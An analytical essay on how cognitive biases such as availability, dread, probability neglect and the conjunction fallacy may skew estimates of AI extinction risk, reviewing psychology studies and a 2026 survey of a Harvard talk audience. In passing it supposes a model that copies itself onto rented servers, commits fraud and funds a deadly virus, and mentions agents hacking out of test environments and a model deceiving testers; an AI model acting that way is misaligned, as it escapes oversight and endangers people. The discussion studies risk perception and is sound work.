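People judge how common something is by its *availability*, the ease with which examples come to mind. In one experiment from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), 74 people recruited through a student newspaper advertisement estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. For scale, the experimenters told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the first group's average estimates (geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme guesses than ordinary averages), next to the actual deaths and the deaths that a local newspaper reported in a year.

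| Cause | Actual deaths | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

In a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people overestimated most causes of death that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated most that killed more. This resembles the quiz-takers' habit of guessing towards the middle, which would happen even without news coverage. The researchers therefore also compared each estimate with what people typically guessed for a cause of that frequency. The estimate for homicide was 2.1 times the typical guess, while the estimate for diabetes was only a third of it. They explained this by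 saying that murders and tornadoes are vivid and get into the papers, while diabetes deaths attract little attention. But lightning is vivid too, and the estimate for it was also only about a third of the typical guess. Warning participants about such biases did not help.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the famous conclusion that people overestimate dramatic causes of death came from inspecting a list of causes, without a statistical test. He sorted the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 quiet ones, then compared people's ranking of each cause with its actual rank. He did this for the original data and for two later studies he had worked on, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries, the media reported dramatic deaths far out of proportion to how often they occurred. Yet only the Americans in the original study reliably overestimated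 them, and the combined data favoured the view that people judge dramatic and quiet causes equally well. His further analyses suggest that, when judging these risks, people mostly think of deaths among those they know and discount what they have seen on the news.

These are only two small studies, and ranks are a coarse measure because someone can put two causes in the right order and still misjudge how far apart they are. Even so, the best-known evidence that news coverage makes people exaggerate dramatic dangers has not held up well.

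People judging the chance of extinction by AI have no deaths among their friends to count, so they may depend on headlines and films more than Pachur's participants did. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in which reading headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks. The experiments don't show that this added worry was a mistake, since a headline can report good evidence and a reader who becomes more worried may be moving closer to the truth.

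### Dread and the unknown

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, ask what makes people fear or accept the risks of a technology. Since the 1970s, they and their colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on scales such as how new each one was and how well people could control it. Many of the scales were correlated, and Slovic reduced them to two dimensions. *Dread* combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential to kill many people at once, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. A hazard is *unknown* if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its harm.

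In a 1987 review, Slovic reported that laypeople's ratings of how risky something was, and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, closely followed dread, while experts' ratings followed the number of deaths. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated one of the original surveys with Americans recruited online and in 2016 reported much the same two dimensions of risk perception.

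An AI that escaped human control would score near the top on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unknown risk. It would be new, few people would understand how it worked, it might hide its intentions until late, and it might kill everyone. An AI that recommends films would score low on dread. A person's rating of "AI" therefore depends on which kind they have in mind. These placements are based on Slovic's definitions, not on a survey.

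It is also unclear whether dread makes people wrong. In 1979, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while 15 experts ranked it twentieth. The laypeople estimated that it caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, but very many in a disastrous one. Their ranking put a lot of weight on rare catastrophes, and how much weight those deserve is a question of values as well as facts.

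Experts may also have underestimated the risk of nuclear accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, which the American government commissioned, estimated in 1975 that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for a total of roughly 14,500 years, so at that rate the expected number of meltdowns was less than one. There had been three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three cores melted. The comparison is rough because the estimate covered only two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than pollution from coal, so experts may still have judged its overall danger more accurately than the public did.

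Some people seem to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by whether they like it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in which people read information about technologies such as nuclear power. When the information made the benefits seem smaller, people also judged the risks to be larger, though they had learned nothing about the risks. This happened more when they had to answer quickly. Emir Efendić and colleagues found largely the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with over 1,500 people in 2021. Yudkowsky also cites a study of financial analysts, who expected higher returns from riskier shares when they knew the shares, but judged unfamiliar shares with high returns to be low-risk.

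This *affect heuristic* could distort views of AI in either direction. An enthusiast would expect large benefits and little danger, and someone who dislikes AI would expect the reverse. Someone who exaggerates AI's power, by contrast, would expect both more benefits and more danger.

### Probability neglect

Even people who know how likely a disaster is may react only to how bad it would be, a tendency that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named *probability neglect*. In an experiment published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a penalty in an imaginary study. Some faced a $20 loss and others a short, painful but harmless electric shock, with a chance of either 1% or 99%.

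| Penalty | Median price to avoid a 1% chance | Median price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but less than one and a half times as much when the threat was an electric shock. The typical participant offered $10 to avoid an almost certain shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one, when a proportional offer would have been about ten cents. They thought that fear responds to the possibility of a shock and hardly at all to the odds.

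In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but an electric shock has no dollar value to multiply, so they have to guess, and they guess badly for ordinary objects as well as frightening events. In a companion to their shock experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee had found that most people preferred $50 to kissing their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting either. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found no such reversal among more than 7,000 people.

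Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz had more success in 2014 with unpleasant outcomes. They asked people to put a price on the side effects of medicines, then to choose between two medicines or between two lotteries with losses equal to those prices. People often chose differently between the medicines than between the lotteries, and paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcome was a side effect. So there is decent evidence that people respond weakly to the probability of an unpleasant event, but it is less clear that emotion is the reason.

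Probability neglect might explain why someone is equally alarmed by a 2% and a 20% chance of extinction by AI. Such a person would not become calmer if the evidence pointed to a lower risk, or more worried if it pointed to a higher one. Probability neglect cannot explain why one person estimates the chance at 2% and another at 20%, because Rottenstreich and Hsee told their participants the probability instead of asking them to estimate it.

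People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. Yudkowsky describes a survey that asked people how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another survey, when the stated number of deaths from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher, people were willing to pay only four times as much. Many other surveys have found that willingness to pay depends more on scale than it did in the bird survey, though it usually rises much less than proportionally.

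This *scope neglect* could lead people to care too little about an extinction risk even if they judge its probability correctly. Yudkowsky suspects something odder as well. He observes, anecdotally, that people who would never hurt a child will hear about human extinction and remark that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.

### Bad news

Bad news tends to affect people more than good news of the same importance. In a 2019 study, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir measured the bodily reactions of more than 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched television news. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories, though individuals varied a great deal and many showed no such pattern. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2001 that people had more confidence in studies reporting a danger to health than in studies reporting none.

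If people treat evidence about AI in the same way, a report that a model deceived its testers will move them more than a report that it did not. Giving alarming studies more weight can be reasonable, though, because one well-documented failure may be stronger evidence than a test in which nothing went wrong. Sharot's experiments on how people judge their own risks seemed to show the opposite tendency, with people taking more notice of good news than of bad, but psychologists still dispute how to interpret them. Someone could have both tendencies, and believe the worst about the world while expecting to be fine personally. Extinction is hard to place because it is both a world event and a personal risk.

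### Expecting the end of the world

If some people are generally inclined to expect disaster, they should show up in surveys about the end of the world. For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third of those adults (28.9%, according to Mediafax's *Aproape o treime dintre americani cred că lumea se va sfârși*) believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited from six religious groups, including nonreligious people, so their figure may not match the whole country's. But VICE's *Americans Are Strangely Into the Apocalypse* reports that they cite other polls with results between 29% and 39%.

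UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a questionnaire that measured five dimensions of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely than others to expect a divine cause and a good outcome. Nonreligious people thought the end was further away and did not look forward to it.

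Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that each respondent read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Respondents said how severe the risk was, how far they could tolerate it, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Mediafax reports that extreme action meant spending 10% of America's national income on the problem, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government and the social order.

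People who thought the end of the world was near judged the risks to be more severe and gave more support to extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected a divine cause gave less support to extreme action. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The researchers were puzzled that people who expected a good ending were both more tolerant of the risks and more willing to support extreme measures. Billet suggests in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can tolerate frightening threats if they believe they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow.

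Billet and his colleagues did not show that these beliefs cause errors about AI. They write that the beliefs matter "irrespective of their accuracy", and they did not measure whether anyone's view of a risk was correct. They also did not manipulate the beliefs, so concluding that AI is dangerous could lead people to expect the end sooner, rather than the reverse. Only about 280 people read about technological risks, and AI was one of several such risks. Each person rated only one kind of risk, so there is no way to tell from the survey whether the same people exaggerate every danger, which would be a clearer sign of catastrophism.

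Respondents also meant different things by "the end of the world". Billet told DW that some meant human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the planet by something like a comet. People who expect a comet or a utopia are making different forecasts, and neither group is forecasting what AI will do.

Some people who say they expect catastrophe may not act on that belief. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) recalls an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar would reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The article concludes that they didn't really believe it, and suggests that some people may enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way. It adds that climate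 scientists who predict catastrophe behave very differently. A stated belief in doom is therefore weak evidence of the probability someone would give after careful thought.

### Disasters that nobody remembers

Availability can also make people too calm, because they have no memory of a disaster that has not happened. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where people refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and where managers seemed to treat the worst flood they had lived through as the worst one possible. Dams then make floods rarer but increase the average damage. In an invented example, a valley floods every five years and each flood costs $10 million, or $2 million a year on average. After engineers build a dam, people put up houses on the plain, and a flood that comes once in fifty years costs $200 million, or $4 million a year on average. Yudkowsky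 cites research by Ian Burton and colleagues that found this pattern.

He infers that people who are used to small accidents will treat them as a limit on how bad things can get, and he extends this to human extinction. If the same applies to AI, incidents such as agents hacking their way out of a test environment could reassure people when little harm follows. The flood research is about real behaviour, but extending it to extinction is an argument by analogy. People can also reason about dangers they have never seen, as they did about nuclear war between two armed powers.

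Hindsight makes past disasters look easier to foresee than they were. Yudkowsky describes a study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, based on a real court case, about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge for blockages. Only 24% of participants who knew what the city had known thought the flood risk called for precautions. Among others who were also told that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent, and telling people to ignore hindsight only lowered this to 56%. Someone who believes the last disaster was obvious may expect the next one to be obvious too. Davies and Roy-Stang worry that policymakers will concentrate on the AI harms that have already happened, such as biased algorithms, because those now look predictable.

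Experts can miss a danger even when they have good reason to look for it. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo expected a yield of four to eight megatons. The bomb released 15 because they had not considered a reaction in one form of lithium. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that a careful calculation may leave out the factor that matters most, but it is a single case that he chose because the calculation failed.

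### Rare events learned from experience

People weigh a rare event differently depending on how they learn about it. In a study published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 50 students written descriptions of gambles. Another 50 learned about the same gambles by pressing computer buttons that produced random outcomes. They could sample for as long as they liked before making a choice that counted. In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

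People who learn the odds by trying a gamble tend to underestimate rare losses, mainly because they try it too few times to see one. In one experiment, students learned about two options by pressing buttons, typically only about 15 times in total. If a gamble has a 10% chance of a big loss, someone who tries it seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing that loss, in which case the gamble looks safe to her. When people read the odds instead, they usually give small probabilities too much weight. Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled the later studies in 2018 and confirmed this gap between experience and description, which was larger when one of the options was certain.

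People could give the risk of an AI catastrophe either too much weight or too little. A person who reads that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone may give that figure too much weight. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without coming to harm may behave as if the chance were zero. But if a catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 67% chance of going 20 years without one (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Those 20 years would be evidence that the annual risk was not very high, but only weak evidence that it was below 2%.

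Yudkowsky borrows an example from Nassim Taleb in which an investment earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. The investor usually makes a profit but loses $10.20 on average. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that a run of successful AI products could mislead investors and governments in the same way. They also cite a laboratory study in which people's learning about such rare, large losses roughly matched a Bayesian model, as long as the researchers removed confusing information and misleading incentives. People can learn about rare disasters under those conditions, but the companies building AI do have misleading incentives.

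### Control, hope and other people's calm

People worry less about risks they think they control. In an experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one the seller gave them. When the seller later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Anton Kühberger and colleagues could not reproduce this result in 1995, but Paul Presson and Victor Benassi's 1996 review of 53 experiments found that people overestimate their control in many settings.

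Andrew Critch, who researches threats to humanity from AI, argued in a 2018 draft that this *illusion of control* matters especially for AI because the danger he fears is that humans will lose control. His argument is strongest for AI developers, who choose how to build and test their systems much as Langer's office workers chose their lottery tickets. But developers, unlike the office workers, do affect the outcome, so their mistake would be to overestimate the influence they have. Lottery experiments can't measure the size of that mistake.

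Hope has a smaller effect on stated probabilities than most people suppose. In experiments that Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed in 2007, people were more likely to predict that an experimenter would draw a card when it won them money than when it cost them money. The influence of their wishes was much less clear when they estimated probabilities instead. Outside the laboratory, Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor had American football fans predict their teams' results through a whole season. The fans remained too optimistic despite weekly feedback and rewards for accuracy.

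Nobody forecasting AI wants everyone to die, so wishful thinking would mostly make estimates of extinction risk too low. But forecasters can have other motives. A developer may want AI to be safe because she owns shares in the company, and a campaigner's reputation may depend on AI being dangerous. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who suggested that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to accept a conclusion they like, but whether it *compels* them to accept one they don't. Both the developer and the campaigner can apply this double standard.

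People also take their cue from how others behave. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came under the door of a room. Yudkowsky reports that 75% of people who were alone reported it. When three unsuspecting participants were together, the smoke was reported only 38% of the time, and someone sitting with two accomplices who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Each person sees the others looking calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. A 2011 review of many studies by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that this *bystander effect* was weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. Yudkowsky thinks it helps explain why more people don't act on existential risks. Other people's behavior would also increase worry in some cases, since an AI researcher whose colleagues are all alarmed may take their alarm as evidence.

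### Lists of biases applied to AI

Yudkowsky, Critch, and Davies and Roy-Stang have each listed biases that might distort judgements about AI or other threats to human survival. The table shows some that are based on research about other subjects.

| Bias | Who applies it to AI | How it might distort judgements of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan) | Critch | Developers keep a design they ought to abandon, so too low |
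| Mere exposure (liking what is familiar) | Critch | Developers come to trust a system because they work with it daily, so too low |
| Illusory truth (believing what one hears repeatedly) | Davies and Roy-Stang | Too high after many doomsday headlines, too low after many assurances from companies |
| Clustering illusion (seeing patterns in chance events) | Davies and Roy-Stang | Too high after a chance run of accidents, too low after a chance run of successes |
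| Order effects (remembering the first and last items best) | Davies and Roy-Stang | Either way, depending on what a person first and most recently heard |
| Treating fiction as evidence | Yudkowsky; Davies and Roy-Stang | Too high if the film shows killer robots, too low if the heroes always save the world |

Some of the research behind these entries is solid. Critch says he picked biases that had held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, and he cites a review of 208 experiments on mere exposure. But growing fond of a shape or a word after seeing it many times is very different from judging whether an AI is safe, and engineers who work with a system every day also find its faults. Escalation of commitment applies more directly, because researchers have found it in software teams.

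None of the three lists reports an experiment in which people judged the danger from AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks and that there should be. Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments for others to run. One would ask people when they first and last heard about advanced AI and how negative each account was, then check whether these predict their present views better than what they heard in between. Another would have people read articles that cite real or fictional AI disasters and then make decisions in a simulation.

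Critch wrote his list of biases for a research agenda about what could go wrong, and almost every bias on it leads people to underestimate the risk. He defended this by arguing that overestimating the risk did not seem to be holding back AI development, since the field had plenty of money and its researchers were mostly optimistic. That was a sensible reason to study underestimation first, but it is weak evidence about whose estimates are wrong. A critic of AI doom could compile an equally long list of biases that make people too afraid, including dread and the tendency to give bad news more weight.

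### Whether the errors cancel

Judging whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI on balance requires knowing the size of each effect as well as its direction. Psychologists have measured these effects in dollars, in shares of people choosing a gamble, or in deaths per year, none of which converts into percentage points on a probability of extinction. How a survey asks for the probability can also change the answer a great deal.

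Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19, and her biases could have multiplied the odds by anything from one fifth to three. If her biases tripled the odds, the unbiased odds would be 1 to 57, a probability of about 2%. If her biases cut them to a fifth, the unbiased odds would be 5 to 19, or about 21%. The limits of one fifth and three are made up, but nobody has measured better ones, and with these limits we can't tell whether her estimate is too high or too low.

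The balance between these influences probably differs from person to person. A developer who has spent years on a system she chose to build, and has seen it work nearly every day, is exposed to most of the influences that make people too calm. Someone who knows AI mainly from films and alarming headlines is exposed to more of the influences that raise fear. A safety researcher may be exposed to both, through daily experience of harmless systems and a circle of worried colleagues. Averaging these people's estimates would cancel their biases only if the biases in each direction were equally strong and equally common in the group.

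Tests on AI, like Hoes and Gilardi's on headlines, would help show how much each influence changes people's judgments of the danger. Showing whether people are too worried would also require an independent estimate of that danger. It is therefore unknown whether people on balance overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI, and experiments on tornadoes, birds or electric shocks cannot settle the question.

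## Detailed scenarios and long chains of steps

Many warnings and promises about AI are stories in which one event leads to the next. Each added event makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but it can also make the story more convincing. People who split a story into steps and multiply the chances can make the opposite mistake and get a figure that is much too low.

### The conjunction fallacy

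Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each one happens. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break, so the forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability.

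The same happened with other events, though the gaps were smaller. Students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller for the oil question because anyone who imagines such a fall thinks of high prices anyway.

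They explain the error by how people think about causes. The chance of the Polish story is a product:

P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break, given an invasion)

If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a break half the time, the chance of both would be 0.5%. A break would be at least that likely overall, since it could also happen without an invasion. But people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that high figure raises their estimate of the chance of both events.

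Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. That rose to 50% when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself, and isn't the first thing a reader would think of.

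### Whether people misread the question

The best-known example of the fallacy concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Between 80% and 90% of people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the error.

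Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people were answering a different question. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and listeners assume that a speaker gives them information for a reason. The description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical, so people take the question to be about which statement fits her better. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the error. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" as if to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical ones. The sample is tiny, and the students explained the word after they had answered, so some may have been justifying their answers.

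This can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same error when betting. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 125 students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the students bet on it, presumably because it had more green.

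Hertwig also suspected that the word "and" contributed to the error. An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. In a 1997 experiment, he asked people how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. The average answers were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". The error disappeared with the last, clearer wording.

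Kahneman disagreed, so he and Hertwig designed further experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. Each participant saw one description and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, participants also had to judge.

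| Description | One other category | No other category | Five other categories, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined to "feminists" by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

As Hertwig had expected, only the ambiguous "and" produced the error when there were no other categories, but the error also occurred with clear wording when other categories were included. Kahneman thought that comparing several descriptions leads people to judge by resemblance. The two still disagreed about what the results meant. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, later questioned whether the "and" explanation holds up in theory.

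The wording matters less for forecasts. Some of the analysts in Istanbul may have read "an invasion and a break" as "either one", which would justify a higher figure. But people made the same error with the earthquake that causes a flood and the murder with a motive, which don't depend on "and". *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog post about the experiment, points out that nobody in Istanbul could have taken "a break" to mean "a break without an invasion", because each group saw only one version.

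People do much better when they can see that one event includes the other. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger, but 65% of students made it larger. Only 25% did so when the questions were about 100 men instead of percentages, and 11% when they also had to say how many of the men were over 55. Readers of a single scenario about AI don't have this help, because they aren't shown the broader event to compare it with.

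### Unpacking

A description can also become more detailed without becoming narrower. "Death from cancer, a heart attack or any other natural cause" is the same event as "death from a natural cause". But when one group of Americans estimated the share of deaths from cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, they gave 18%, 22% and 33%, a total of 73%. Another group estimated the share from natural causes as a whole at 58%.

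Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is then

P(H, A) = *s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A))

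Listing the ways H could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called *unpacking* it, usually increases *s*(H). If "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has 19, the judged probability is 5%. If a list of three kinds of catastrophe brings the support to 2.1, it rises to 10%. If someone instead lists the ways in which things could turn out well, and the support for "it doesn't" grows from 19 to 39, it falls to 2.5%. (These amounts of support are invented.)

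Unpacking also affects doctors' judgments. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a young actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", which they gave 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

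The longer list may have produced the better answer, since it could have reminded the doctors of diseases they had overlooked. Reminders can't explain the results of another of their experiments, in which 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving it, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. Each was higher than the rate in published studies. No doctor could have forgotten that the patient might live or die, so Redelmeier and colleagues think that merely naming an outcome drew attention to it.

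The problem went away when there were only two outcomes. One group of students put the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another group put his chance of dying there at 21%. But a forecaster who adds up separate estimates for an AI takeover, an AI-made pandemic and an AI-assisted dictatorship should expect the total to be too high. The effect is not universal, however. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals below 100% as well as above it, and other researchers found that listing untypical examples can lower a judgement.

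### Stories of takeover and abundance

These experiments were about Poland, floods and heart attacks, so applying them to AI is an inference. The claim that AI will kill most people by 2040 could come true in many ways. In one, a company's model copies itself onto rented servers in 2034, earns money by fraud, and pays a laboratory to make a deadly virus. This one story must be less probable than the general claim. But a reader who can't see how software could kill anyone may find the story more believable, because the virus supplies a cause she had not thought of.

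Hopeful stories work the same way. In one, AI has found cures for most cancers by 2034, electricity is almost free, and every family lives on a dividend from the data centres. This requires scientific success, cheap power and a government that shares the profits. A reader impressed by the cures may hardly notice that the dividend depends on politics.

Reassurances can also be too detailed. Yudkowsky's example is someone who says a technology is no threat to humanity because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them could be fatal. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. He cites work by Tversky and Kahneman which found that people overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will.

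Vivid threats can attract money that would do more good elsewhere. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students due to fly to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights, and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, including the flights. Similarly, a government might spend more on stopping the virus in the story than on measures that would help against many kinds of AI failure.

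Showing that a particular story is improbable does not show that the danger is small. As Yudkowsky points out, humanity could go extinct in many ways, including some that nobody has foreseen. If a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the virus story accounts for half a percentage point of that, refuting the story should lower her estimate to about 9.5%. But if she arrived at 10% only because the story was gripping, her estimate should fall much further.

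Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set limits on its probability. By the conjunction rule, for example, anyone who gives the virus story a 1% chance must give at least a 1% chance to AI killing most people. But Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

The experiments also don't show that the detailed version misled people. The students' estimates were inconsistent, but the 2.2% for any flood may have been too low, rather than the 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake being too high. The earthquake may have reminded them of a real danger. People who have never pictured an AI catastrophe could be underestimating its probability for the same reason, and a detailed scenario could make their estimates more accurate.

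Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. *AI 2027* named dates and quantities, which let its authors grade it, but nobody can grade a warning that AI may one day be dangerous.

### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how much one presentation of the case for extinction from AI changed the estimates of people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and for another 13 from the audience.

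About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of these ranges, but a median calculated this way can only move from one midpoint to another. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

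| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before. Newcomers' estimates changed most, although before the talk people's estimates had not differed significantly by familiarity with the arguments. The fall among the experts comes from only two people.

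Newcomers would change their estimates most if Soares had good arguments, because the arguments were new to them, but also if he merely told a persuasive story, because they knew the fewest objections. Kestin and Soares interpret the results as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, but a gripping story can also make people more confident. The newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's, after about an hour with one speaker.

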